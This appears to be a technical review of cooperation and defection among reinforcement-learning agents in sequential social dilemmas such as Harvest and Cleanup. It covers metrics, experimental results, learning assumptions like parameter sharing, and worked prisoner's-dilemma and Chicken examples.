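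- Sustainability: the average step at which players collect their rewards. A higher figure means that the rewards came later.
- Peace: the average number of players who are in the game at any step, and not sitting out after a hit.

Two hypothetical groups of four players each play a 100-step game of Harvest. The first group never fights, but it strips the map of apples in 20 steps, and each player gets 10. In the second group, one player drives the others off and harvests slowly until the end. That player collects 70 apples, while the others get 10 each and spend half the episode out of the game.

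| | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability | Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful group that strips the map | 0.4 | 1.0 | about 10 | 4.0 |
| Group with one dominant player | 1.0 | 0.55 | about 50 | 2.5 |

The second group does better on efficiency and sustainability and worse on equality and peace. Three of its players are no better off than anyone in the first group, so reporting only efficiency would make one player's monopoly look like successful cooperation.

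Efficiency and equality diverge in the same way in real results. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* reports two sets of Cleanup programs with almost the same efficiency (3.16 and 3.20) but different equality (0.98 and 0.55). In another run, where every agent cleaned and none ate, equality was a perfect 1.00 but efficiency was −2.87.

The equality and sustainability formulas can both give misleadingly high scores. If the group's total return is negative, which fines or cleaning penalties can cause, an unequal group scores above 1 on equality. For example, returns of −10 and 0 give a score of 1.5. Sustainability measures when rewards are collected, not how much of the resource remains, so a group that waits until step 90 and then collects everything scores very well.

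Guo and colleagues added a measure specific to each environment, such as the number of apples left on the map in Harvest. A higher count isn't always better, because players can leave too many. In the open version, agents with an added penalty for earning a lot relative to the others left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for agents trained on the group's total reward, but they collected only about 255 in all, compared with 420.

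## Do self-interested learners cooperate in these environments?

Whether self-interested learners cooperate depends on the game, its settings and the learners. In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents can learn anything from peaceful collecting to constant attack. In Cleanup and Harvest, groups usually do badly when each agent learns only from its own reward. Agents can do badly because they fail to learn behaviour that would have earned them more reward, so a poor result doesn't always show that defecting was the more rewarding choice.

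### The 2017 experiments

Leibo and colleagues trained two agents at a time, each with its own deep Q-network. This is a neural network that estimates, for every action an agent could take now, how much discounted reward will follow. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × highest estimate at the next step

Suppose an agent's estimate for stepping forward is 2. It steps forward and collects an apple worth 1, and its highest estimate at the next step is 1.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the estimate for stepping forward rises. The agents either took the action with the highest estimate or moved at random, and the share of random moves fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training.

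Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and training in Gathering ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a player stayed out after being hit. Agents fired the beam more often if they had trained with scarcer apples or longer exclusions. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

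In Wolfpack, the researchers varied the bonus for hunting together and the capture radius, which is how close a wolf must be to share the reward. More wolves were present at each capture when either was larger.

### How the agents' own settings matter

Leibo and colleagues also kept the games the same and varied the agents' discount factor, the amount of past experience each agent stored and trained on, and the size of its neural network.

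| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | more | more |
| More stored experience | less | less |
| Larger network | more | less |

Patience makes agents less cooperative in Gathering, whereas it helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The benefit of attacking in Gathering comes later, when the attacker has time alone with the apples. Apples that arrive 20 steps later count for 82 per cent of their value at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 but only 12 per cent at γ = 0.9, so an impatient agent has little reason to attack. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one player could not collect the apples as fast as they grew back.

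The agents trained on random samples from a store of recent experience, which held either 100,000 or a million steps. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other agent behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in Gathering the larger store helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and that in Wolfpack it helps the wolves learn to hunt together.

Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games because the harder behaviour is different in each. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to attack, it has to find a moving target and line up the beam. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to catch the prey, whereas a cooperating wolf must also keep track of its partner and time the capture. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, so it leads to more attacks in Gathering and more joint hunting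 in Wolfpack.

Peaceful behaviour in Gathering is weak evidence of cooperation, since an agent with a small network may leave its rival alone because it never learned to aim.

### Did the agents converge to defection?

In the 2017 experiments by Leibo and colleagues, some independent agents learned to defect, but others learned to collect apples peacefully or hunt together, depending on the environment and the agents' settings. Later papers sometimes oversimplify these results. For example, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, write that Leibo and colleagues showed that independent agents "converge to defection even when mutual cooperation yields higher welfare".

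The payoff matrices may be one source of the confusion. Most of the matrices for Gathering showed a prisoner's dilemma, but a matrix only compares two existing policies and doesn't show which policy an agent would learn in that setting.

The results also don't show that independent learners often overcome a dilemma. Agents were most peaceful where apples were plentiful, and in some of those settings they may have had nothing to gain by fighting. Peaceful behaviour is evidence of cooperation in a dilemma only if the agents were capable of attacking and would have gained by it.

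### Learning to overharvest

Perolat and colleagues used the same type of learner in Harvest, with twelve agents on an open map. The group went through three phases.

Apples remained plentiful until about episode 900. The agents began by moving at random, collected apples when they came across them, and soon stopped using the beam because it brought no benefit. The group's total reward was already close to its peak.

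The agents then became good at finding apples, and the group's reward fell sharply. They harvested so fast that the apples could not recover, and about halfway through an episode none were left. At the lowest point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when the agents moved at random.

The total began to recover from about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to hit one another when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful. Each hit took a player out of the game for a while, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time and the apples lasted through the episode. If a third of the agents are out at any moment, for example, eight are harvesting instead of twelve.

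When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably and often ran out of apples before the episode ended. The recovery therefore depended heavily on conflict. Someone who looked only at total reward could easily mistake the recovery for learned restraint.

The beam also let agents control territory. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use it. That agent stayed in a small part of the map, kept the others out and left enough apples for more to grow back, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining area. It also collected more apples than the others. An agent that can guard its apples benefits from leaving some unpicked, because it will be the one to collect the new growth.

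Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a beam and added walls that divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region grew apples faster than the rest. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

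### Selfish agents in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with an actor-critic method, in which a neural network both chooses actions and estimates future reward. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. The beam in this version of Harvest only imposes a fine, so fighting can't directly reduce the number of harvesters the way it did in the experiments of Perolat and colleagues.

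Starting some agents near the waste doesn't seem to be enough to solve Cleanup. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent version in which two agents always start near the waste and two near the orchard. Methods that relied heavily on individual rewards still failed to learn effectively.

By contrast, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained only two selfish agents at a time in Cleanup, and in all 20 runs one became a cleaner and the other a free-rider. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. Ten runs used the normal rules, and ten used a cleaning beam that failed half the time. With the unreliable beam, the pair collected about 120 apples per episode, of which the free-rider took roughly five sixths, judging by the equality score.

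This resembles the game of Chicken, because the cleaner was exploited but still earned some reward, and there would have been no apples if neither agent had cleaned. The pair still collected fewer apples than agents whose rewards combined altruism and fairness. Those agents collected about 310 under the same conditions, usually with both cleaning.

In Harvest, pairs of selfish agents improved quickly, peaked and then declined. By the end of training they were collecting about 490 apples per episode, while the altruistic and fair agents collected about 720, close to the selfish agents' peak. The decline resembles the collapse that Perolat and colleagues observed, except that the selfish agents in Harvest did not recover.

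### Individual and common reward in SocialJax

SocialJax provides newer results for more environments. Guo and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. They compared individual reward, where each agent learns from its own reward, with common reward, where every agent learns from the group's total. The table gives the average return under each.

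| Environment | Individual reward | Common reward | Individual as a share of common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 | 24% |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 | 21% |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 | 20% |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 | 0% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 | 61% |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 398 | 58% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 | 63% |

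Agents trained on individual reward earned lower returns in all nine environments, but the gap varied widely. Selfish agents did relatively well in Coop Mining, where two to four players who mine gold together each immediately receive 8 points, compared with 1 for mining iron alone. In Gift Refinement, where only the recipient benefits from a gift, selfish agents gave away almost nothing.

In the Arena, selfish agents collected 59 "cooperate" tokens, not far below the 74 collected by agents with a common reward, even though defecting brings a higher immediate payoff. Immediate rewards for cooperating therefore don't fully explain when selfish agents cooperate.

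In Coins, self-interest can look like partial cooperation. Selfish agents collected about 101 coins of their own colour and had a combined return of 39, whereas two fully greedy agents would score 0. Since each coin of the wrong colour lowers the pair's total by 1, a return of 39 implies that they also took about 62 of those.

Even a selfish agent that has to choose between a coin of its own colour and one of the other colour should usually take its own. Either coin gives it a reward of 1, but taking its own also prevents the other player from taking that coin, which would reduce the agent's reward by 2.

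Common reward is also an imperfect measure of what a group can achieve. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues got their best result, 1,780, when agents valued another agent's reward at half their own. Agents with a common reward reached only 970, even though they had no conflict of interest. When everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions helped, and it can be rewarded while doing nothing.

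### Why did the group fail?

A group can fail because of its incentives or because of what its agents learned. If incentives are the cause, no agent could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. In a learning failure, at least one agent could have earned more, but training did not find the better behaviour. The agent may never have tried the right sequence of actions, or it may have tried it without connecting the later reward to those actions, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

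When Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small Harvest map, it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. The learning method can therefore produce restraint when the agent itself receives the benefit.

Under the regrowth rule, an agent has less reason to leave an apple uneaten when other players are around. Suppose one apple remains in a patch, surrounded by twelve empty squares where apples can grow. Each square has a 1 per cent chance of producing an apple at each step, so the first new apple takes about nine steps on average. A lone agent loses little by waiting. But if another player has a 10 per cent chance of taking the last apple at each step, it will be gone within nine steps about 60 per cent of the time.

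This supports an explanation based on incentives, but it doesn't rule out a learning problem, because a lone agent also has an easier task when nobody else is changing the number of apples. Wei and colleagues trained pairs in Harvest on the average of both agents' rewards, which removes the conflict of interest. These pairs also improved and then declined, finishing at about 580 apples per episode compared with 720 for the altruistic and fair agents. Their overharvesting must therefore have been a failure of learning. The comparison used only one random seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

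In Cleanup, cleaning is hard to discover because the reward comes only after an agent has reached the river, cleared enough waste, returned to the orchard and found apples there. More generally, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Matrix* that agents have to acquire basic skills before they can combine them into cooperation. Even agents that know how to clean may do it at the wrong time. They might all eat until the apples run out and then all clean at once, which is fair but wastes effort.

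The 20 runs by Wei and colleagues show that pairs of selfish agents can learn to clean, but they don't show that larger groups can. Adding agents weakens the incentive to clean, because each cleaner gets a smaller share of the benefit. It also makes cleaning harder to learn, because the effect of one agent's work is harder to detect.

In the SocialJax version, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean, so a group with no cleaners can stay that way even if three of its members would gain by starting together. The selfish agents cleared about 9 river tiles per episode, compared with 110 under common reward. They evidently used the cleaning beam at times, but too little to benefit from it.

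*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that the Schelling diagram by Hughes and colleagues showed greed in Cleanup when the other four players were cooperators. Greed can therefore explain why a fifth player would stop cooperating, but it does not explain this result, in which no player cooperates in the first place.

**Individual and common reward.** SocialJax compares individual and common reward while keeping the game and the learning method the same. Common reward removes the incentive to free-ride, but it also makes cleaning easier to discover. If one agent clears some waste and another picks the new apple, the cleaner is rewarded immediately, without having to return to the orchard. The jump from 0 to 970 in Clean Up could come from the change in incentives, the better feedback, or both.

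Hughes and colleagues tested the effect of timing more directly. They gave some agents an extra penalty when their rewards differed from those of others, which improved cooperation. The improvement disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty, so the timing of a signal can determine whether agents learn from it. The experiment delayed an added penalty rather than the apples, so it supports the credit assignment explanation only indirectly.

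**Agents that know the rules.** An experiment with language models comes closer to separating the effects of ignorance from those of incentives. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in versions of Clean Up and Harvest with hidden rules. In most experiments, five copies of one model played five trials with the same map and rules. The models weren't trained during the experiments, but they could keep notes from one trial to the next.

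In the cleaning game, agents had to learn which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Nearly all of this learning happened in the first two trials. After that, for almost every model, fewer agents did the cleaning. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4, total cleaning stayed high, which suggests that the agents were dividing up the work. In teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, total cleaning and returns both fell. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

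Some agents stopped cleaning after they had been doing it, so ignorance of the tools can't explain why they stopped. Incentives may not fully explain it either, because their teams then earned less. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agents credited a good trial to their own harvesting and overlooked how much the cleaning had contributed. If so, they made a credit assignment error even though the system could describe the dilemma in words.

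In the harvesting game, every team eventually used up the apples. Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should wait for regrowth, and their teams kept the orchards productive for much longer than the others. From the third trial, however, almost all of these agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because others took the apples. When a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent played with four different models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did for the other models' teams. This was more likely a response to the other players than a failure to understand regrowth, which the model had shown it understood. Each game had only three sampled sets of rules, so the differences between models are less certain than the general pattern.

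A more direct test would be to take a trained group, fix the behaviour of all but one agent, and train that agent until it stops improving. If it finds a way to earn more by cooperating, the original group had failed to learn a better strategy. If it finds nothing better than defecting, incentives more likely explain the lack of cooperation, although the search might still have missed a better strategy.

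The Externality Mushrooms experiment by Willis and colleagues comes close to testing whether selfish agents fail to cooperate because of their rewards or because of how they learn. Agents that started together failed, while those that joined one at a time did not. The rewards were the same in both cases, so the failure came from how the agents that started together had learned.

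## What does the standard set-up assume about how agents learn?

Starting all the agents' training together, which made the difference in Externality Mushrooms, is one of six assumptions about learning that experimenters usually adopt as a bundle, although they could vary each one separately:

1. Same learning rule: every agent uses the same algorithm, such as Q-learning or PPO.
2. Same settings: the agents have the same learning rate (how far one update moves the policy), discount factor, exploration schedule and network size.
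3. Simultaneous updates: all the agents change their policies at the same moments.
4. Joint start: all the agents begin untrained, so an agent's partners are usually about as skilled as it is.
5. Fixed partners: the same agents play together throughout training.
6. Others as environment: each agent learns as if its partners were part of the scenery.

*Symmetric updates* means that the agents use the same update rule and settings and update at the same time. An experiment can have symmetric updates and still break another assumption, for example by giving the agents new partners every few episodes.

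### What papers adopt and what they state

The table compares four papers. Leibo and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds, and the other two papers use the prisoner's dilemma itself. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 900 agents on a square grid, where each agent plays against its four neighbours. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two agents in the repeated game. In the table, "stated" means the paper describes the choice, and "implied" means the choice follows from the procedure.

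| Assumption | Leibo and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Weng and Lee | Bertrand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | stated: a Q-network each | stated: one PPO network for all in the main results | stated: one Q-network for all | stated: one table of estimates for both |
| Same settings | implied: one list of defaults | implied: one list of settings | stated | implied by the shared table |
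| Simultaneous updates | implied | implied by the shared network | stated | implied by the shared table |
| Joint start | implied | implied | implied | stated: both begin as constant defectors |
| Fixed partners | implied | implied | stated: fixed neighbours | stated: a copy of itself |
| Others as environment | stated and defended | implied by "independent" PPO | stated | implied by the update rule |

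The assumption that Leibo and colleagues defend most fully is that each agent treats the others as part of its environment. They call this a kind of bounded rationality. They wanted to describe the social effects of a given learning rule, not work out what an agent should do, so an environment that shifts as the partner learns was part of what they meant to model. They also say that their model covers only cooperation that arises from habit, not from conscious deliberation.

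Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give a more practical reason. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has eight actions, two agents have 64 joint actions and seven have about 2.1 million. Independent learning avoids this problem, but performance suffers because each agent ignores that its partners are changing. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, call such agents naive and contrast them with learning-aware agents, which take their partners' learning into account.

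Shared settings get much less attention. In the 2017 update rule, each player has its own estimates and rewards, but the learning rate has no player index.

Simultaneous updates are also easy to overlook because they follow from how the software runs. With the settings Guo and colleagues list for Clean Up, the agents play 256 parallel episodes of 1,000 steps before the network updates. Each update responds to how an agent's partners behaved in that batch, but the partners are updated at the same time.

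The training run lasts 300 million steps, or 300,000 episodes, so the agents have a long time to adapt to one another. For most games in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the experimenters trained one agent per seat and shuffled the roles between episodes, so agents changed roles but kept the same partners.

### Two learners, or one learner playing both sides

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent leaves out when it treats its partner as fixed. Suppose the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, and the payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The first player's expected payoff is

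3*pq* + 0 × *p*(1 − *q*) + 4(1 − *p*)*q* + 1 × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* + 3*q*

The gradient, the rate at which this payoff changes as *p* increases, is −1. A learner that follows its own gradient therefore cooperates less, whatever *q* is. The second player's payoff is 1 − *q* + 3*p*, so the same applies to that player.

If both start at 0.5, each earns 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each moves to 0.4. The first player gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.3 from the other's, so its payoff falls to 1.8. After five updates neither player cooperates and each earns 1, even though every update moved each player in the direction that would have raised its own payoff if the other had not changed.

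Now suppose a single number *p* controls both players. Each earns 1 + 2*p*, and the gradient is +2. With the same starting point and learning rate, *p* rises to 0.7, then 0.9, then its maximum of 1, where each player earns 3.

The +2 combines two effects. Raising *p* lowers the first player's payoff by 1 through its own behaviour and raises it by 3 through the other player's. An independent learner counts only the loss, which is correct in a one-shot game because its choice doesn't influence what a separate player does. The learner with one variable reaches cooperation because it chooses for both players, which removes the dilemma.

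### Parameter sharing

Parameter sharing means training one neural network to control several agents. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the method to 1993, and its use with deep networks in cooperative tasks to 2017. Whether sharing produces cooperation, as the single variable *p* does, depends on how the update assigns credit for rewards.

When agents learn from individual rewards, each player's reward normally counts only towards that player's own actions. The calculation for each player treats the other's behaviour as fixed. In the example, each player contributes a gradient of −1, for a total of −2, so the shared network still moves to defection.

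If both seats instead learn from the group's total reward, 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*, each seat contributes +2 to the gradient and the shared network moves to cooperation. Another option is to keep the first player's reward as the goal but credit it to both players' actions, which gives a gradient of −1 + 3 = +2, as in the single-variable case.

SocialJax compares shared and separate networks in a real environment. Guo and colleagues found essentially the same learning curves with both. The paper's main results come from shared networks, and agents trained on individual rewards still failed in Clean Up, so sharing the network was not enough to produce cooperation.

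Even so, Hertz and colleagues warn that sharing some or all of the network weights can change how a model should be interpreted, and they describe only the case where each agent has its own network. An agent with its own network can represent a person who learns from personal experience, whereas a shared network learns from every agent's experience. In Gathering, a shared network would learn from both sides of every attack, and a tactic that worked for one player would immediately be available to the other. This is a strange way to model two people competing for food, though it may be reasonable for robots running the same software.

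Sharing can also stop players from settling into different roles. In Chicken, with payoffs of R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, suppose the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first player earns *p* + 4*q* − 2*pq* on average, and the gradient with respect to *p* is 1 − 2*q*, so it should cooperate more when *q* is below 1/2 and less when *q* is above 1/2.

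Suppose both players start with a 0.8 probability of cooperating and update simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.1. Both probabilities fall to 0.5 and stay there, and each player earns 2. If the players take turns updating instead, the first moves to 0.74. The second then faces a slightly less cooperative partner, so it moves only to 0.752. The gap keeps growing until the first player always defects and earns 4, while the second always cooperates and earns 1. The rule, learning rate and starting point are the same in both cases, so the order of updates alone changes the outcome.

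In practice, random differences between separate networks would usually break the tie, but a shared network with a single *p* cannot break it. Players that share a network can still take different roles if each player's input includes a label identifying that player (called agent indication) or if the players see different things. In Clean Up, one network could learn to clean when a player is near the river and pick apples when a player is in the orchard.

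Weng and Lee found a case in which sharing a network made cooperation more fragile. Their 900 agents all used the same network, learned from their own rewards and could see their own and their neighbours' previous actions. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 1, and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator received more than 1, and the cooperator lost the amount by which that reward exceeded 1.

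Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, and the collapse was worst when the payoffs strongly favoured defection. Dividing the agents at random among ten separately trained networks consistently made cooperation more robust. Since the payoffs stayed the same, incentives alone can't explain the difference. Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which came to represent cooperative and defecting behaviour in increasingly similar ways.

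They also gave the agents information about training progress and the amount of exploration. This delayed the collapse and sometimes partly reversed it. Agents that treat their partners as a fixed environment may therefore do better with some indication of how that environment is changing.

### Identical learners that cooperate

Two results for Q-learners show that identical self-interested learners do not always end up defecting, unlike those in the one-shot gradient example. Each result depends on specific conditions.

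Bertrand and colleagues studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two players that remember the previous round and share one table of estimated values for each action in each situation. They proved that such players can move from constant defection to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

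An example shows how the change happens. It uses the payoffs from the one-shot example, a discount factor of 0.6 and these invented starting estimates:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

1. The players begin by defecting, because 5 is more than 4. Each round of mutual defection pays only 1, so the estimate of 5 falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. When it drops below 4, both players switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
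2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because they still defect after cooperating. The estimate of 7 for that defection falls towards 4.375. When it drops below 6, they start cooperating after mutual cooperation too.
3. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises from 6 towards 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

The proof requires several conditions:

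- The players are patient enough. The discount factor must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 with these payoffs. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round.
- The starting estimates are optimistic in the right places. Here, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be between 2.5 and 4.375, and the one for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 4.375 and 7.5. If the first had been 2, the players would never have tried cooperating.
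- Exploration and the learning rate are low. In tests with 100 runs for each combination of settings, no run reached cooperation when the exploration parameter was 0.2.
- The agent learns by self-play, meaning that it plays against a copy of itself.

Self-play explains much of this result. Two players with the same table and the same recent history make the same choice. Without exploration, they experience only mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so the temptation payoff of 4 never enters their estimates. In this respect they resemble the learner with a single variable *p*, even though each update uses only one player's reward.

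Without exploration, the players also never learn how to respond after one cooperates and the other defects. They defect in that situation because they began as constant defectors, so they started with the punishment that makes Pavlov stable rather than learning it. This is less of a concern in the researchers' test with neural networks. After 500 iterations against a random player, the network began playing itself, and at first it cooperated with a partner who had just defected. It learned to defect in response only after about 6,000 iterations.

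Once the players have reached Pavlov, their cooperation doesn't depend on self-play in the same way, because Pavlov is an equilibrium and a separate self-interested player could not gain by abandoning it. Bertrand and colleagues still call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, because their proof relies on it. They cite earlier simulations in which learners with separate tables changed strategies over time but mostly played Pavlov.

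**Cooperation without memory.** *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learners that have separate tables and no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot punish a partner for defecting. Each of the two players has $2 and can keep it or put it into a pool, which is multiplied by a factor *g* between 1 and 2 and shared equally. At *g* = 1.8, two cooperators earn $3.60 each and two defectors earn $2 each. A lone defector earns $3.80, and its partner earns $1.80.

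The learners cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles, even though defecting always earns 0.2 more than cooperating. While both cooperate, each player occasionally tries defecting and finds that it earns slightly more. Eventually one player switches. The other then earns less from cooperating and soon switches too. Both now find that defecting earns only about 2. They rarely try cooperating during this period, so their estimates for it still reflect the earlier mutual cooperation. Cooperating looks better again, and both return to it.

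Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each player's rewards depend on what both do.

Coupling occurs only if the exploration rate stays below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). This limit is about 67 per cent at *g* = 1.8 but only 18 per cent at *g* = 1.2, where cooperation is less valuable. The starting estimates must also be in the right range, and the proof assumes that both players start with the same estimates. Simulations without that assumption produced similar cycles.

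Cooperation here depends on an agent learning more slowly about the action it rarely takes. At 10 per cent exploration, the preferred action gets 95 per cent of the updates and the other action gets 5 per cent. If an agent could also work out the reward it would have received from the action it didn't take, it would update both estimates every round and learn to defect, regardless of its partner's algorithm. Banchio and Mantegazza call this synchronous learning. The term refers to one agent updating the estimates for all its actions together, whether or not different agents update at the same time.

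The same mechanism can keep prices high. In their simplest market, two sellers charge either 0.5 or 2. Each earns 0.625 if both charge the low price and 1 if both charge the high one. A seller that undercuts the other earns 1.25 and leaves the other with nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Sellers that update their estimate for only the price they charged can stay at the high price, while those that update their estimates for both prices end up defecting to the low one, which is better for buyers.

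Pavlov players have a good reason to keep cooperating, whereas the memoryless players cooperate because their estimates are wrong. Both sets of experiments also used a mild dilemma. At *g* = 1.8, a player gains 0.2 by defecting against a cooperator, while mutual cooperation is worth 1.6 more than mutual defection. The corresponding figures in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are 1 and 2.

Giving agents memory and having them all learn in the same way doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows that a population of gradient learners that respond to their partner's last move converges to constant defection when they all have the same learning rate, although unequal rates can change this.

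### Why experimenters keep the symmetry

Symmetry makes experiments simpler because there is only one algorithm to program and one set of settings to tune. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) reports that sharing a network also greatly reduces the number of parameters and shortens training, though sharing indiscriminately can harm learning.

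It also helps with comparisons between algorithms, which is why *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) used parameter sharing with every algorithm. On one map of a StarCraft combat benchmark, PPO's median win rate was 88 per cent with sharing and 11 per cent without. But those agents were on the same team, so sharing a network raised no questions about conflicting interests. Sharing needs more justification in a study of whether separate agents will cooperate.

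Giving every agent the same learning rule also avoids favouring one of them. If one agent learns faster and ends up with most of the apples, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the game and how much from its faster learning. Identical learners are sometimes realistic too, as when competing sellers license the same pricing software.

The benchmarks don't require this symmetry. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) accepts any training method, but it defines a population in a way that "deliberately penalizes heterogeneous specialization", because it is meant to test agents that can take on whatever role the situation requires.

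How much the symmetry affects the outcome depends on the game and the learning method. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, it matters very little for gradient learners. Each player's gradient is −1 whatever the other does, so players would still learn to defect if one learned faster, started later or had a different partner. In Chicken, changing the order of updates is enough to turn an equal outcome into an unequal one. For the Q-learners, cooperation depended on their experiences rising and falling together, which is more likely when the learners are alike.

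Training only groups of identical agents can also make fragile cooperation look robust, because it doesn't show whether different agents could exploit them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the agents they penalized for earning more than others were easy to exploit, and that cooperation required a whole population of them.

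## What happens when agents learn differently from one another?

Differences in learning rate can be enough to make a population of selfish learners cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all using the same gradient rule and updating at the same time. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up defecting. When the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the agents ended up cooperating in almost every round.

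### When it pays to cooperate more

In this version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* = 1/2 and raises the other player's by *b* = 1. Two cooperators earn 1/2 each per round, and two defectors earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1, and the cooperator loses 1/2.

An agent's strategy consists of two probabilities. The agent cooperates with probability *p* if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability *q* if its partner defected. Its forgiveness is *q*, and its reciprocity is *r* = *p* − *q*. Tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, so its reciprocity is 1. Constant cooperation and constant defection both have a reciprocity of 0, because neither responds to the partner.

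Suppose an agent cooperates in a share *x* of all rounds. In the long run its partner cooperates in a share *y*, which depends on the partner's own *p*, *q* and *r*:

*y* = *px* + *q*(1 − *x*) = *q* + *rx*

The agent gains *b* when its partner cooperates and pays *c* when it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is

*by* − *cx* = *bq* + (*br* − *c*)*x*

Cooperating more raises this payoff only if *br* is greater than *c*, so the partner's reciprocity must exceed *c*/*b*, which is 1/2 here. Each extra act of cooperation directly lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. If the partner has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the partner's response raises it by 0.8 on average. If the partner has *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, the response raises it by only 0.3.

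Each agent in the simulation plays all the others and then takes a step in the direction that most increases its average payoff.

### What slow learners preserve

The agents start with random values of *p* and *q*. Their average reciprocity is 0, so at first every agent gains by cooperating less, and both *p* and *q* fall. If all the agents learn at the same rate, the highest values of *p* have already dropped by the time nobody forgives. Too few reciprocal agents remain to reward cooperation, and the population ends up always defecting.

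When learning rates differ, the fast learners are defecting almost constantly before the slow ones have changed much, so the slow learners then face mostly defectors. The probability *p* matters only after a partner has cooperated, which now happens so rarely that an agent gains almost nothing by lowering *p*. In a population of only constant defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as *p*. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving but still return cooperation when they meet it, a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

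A few highly reciprocal agents can have a large effect because two of them can keep cooperation going for many rounds. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, in a population that no longer forgives, one partner with a reciprocity of 0.9 pulls an agent with the same reciprocity towards cooperation about as strongly as 40 partners at 0.1 push it towards defection. The agents near tit-for-tat become more forgiving first, and the defectors start cooperating later.

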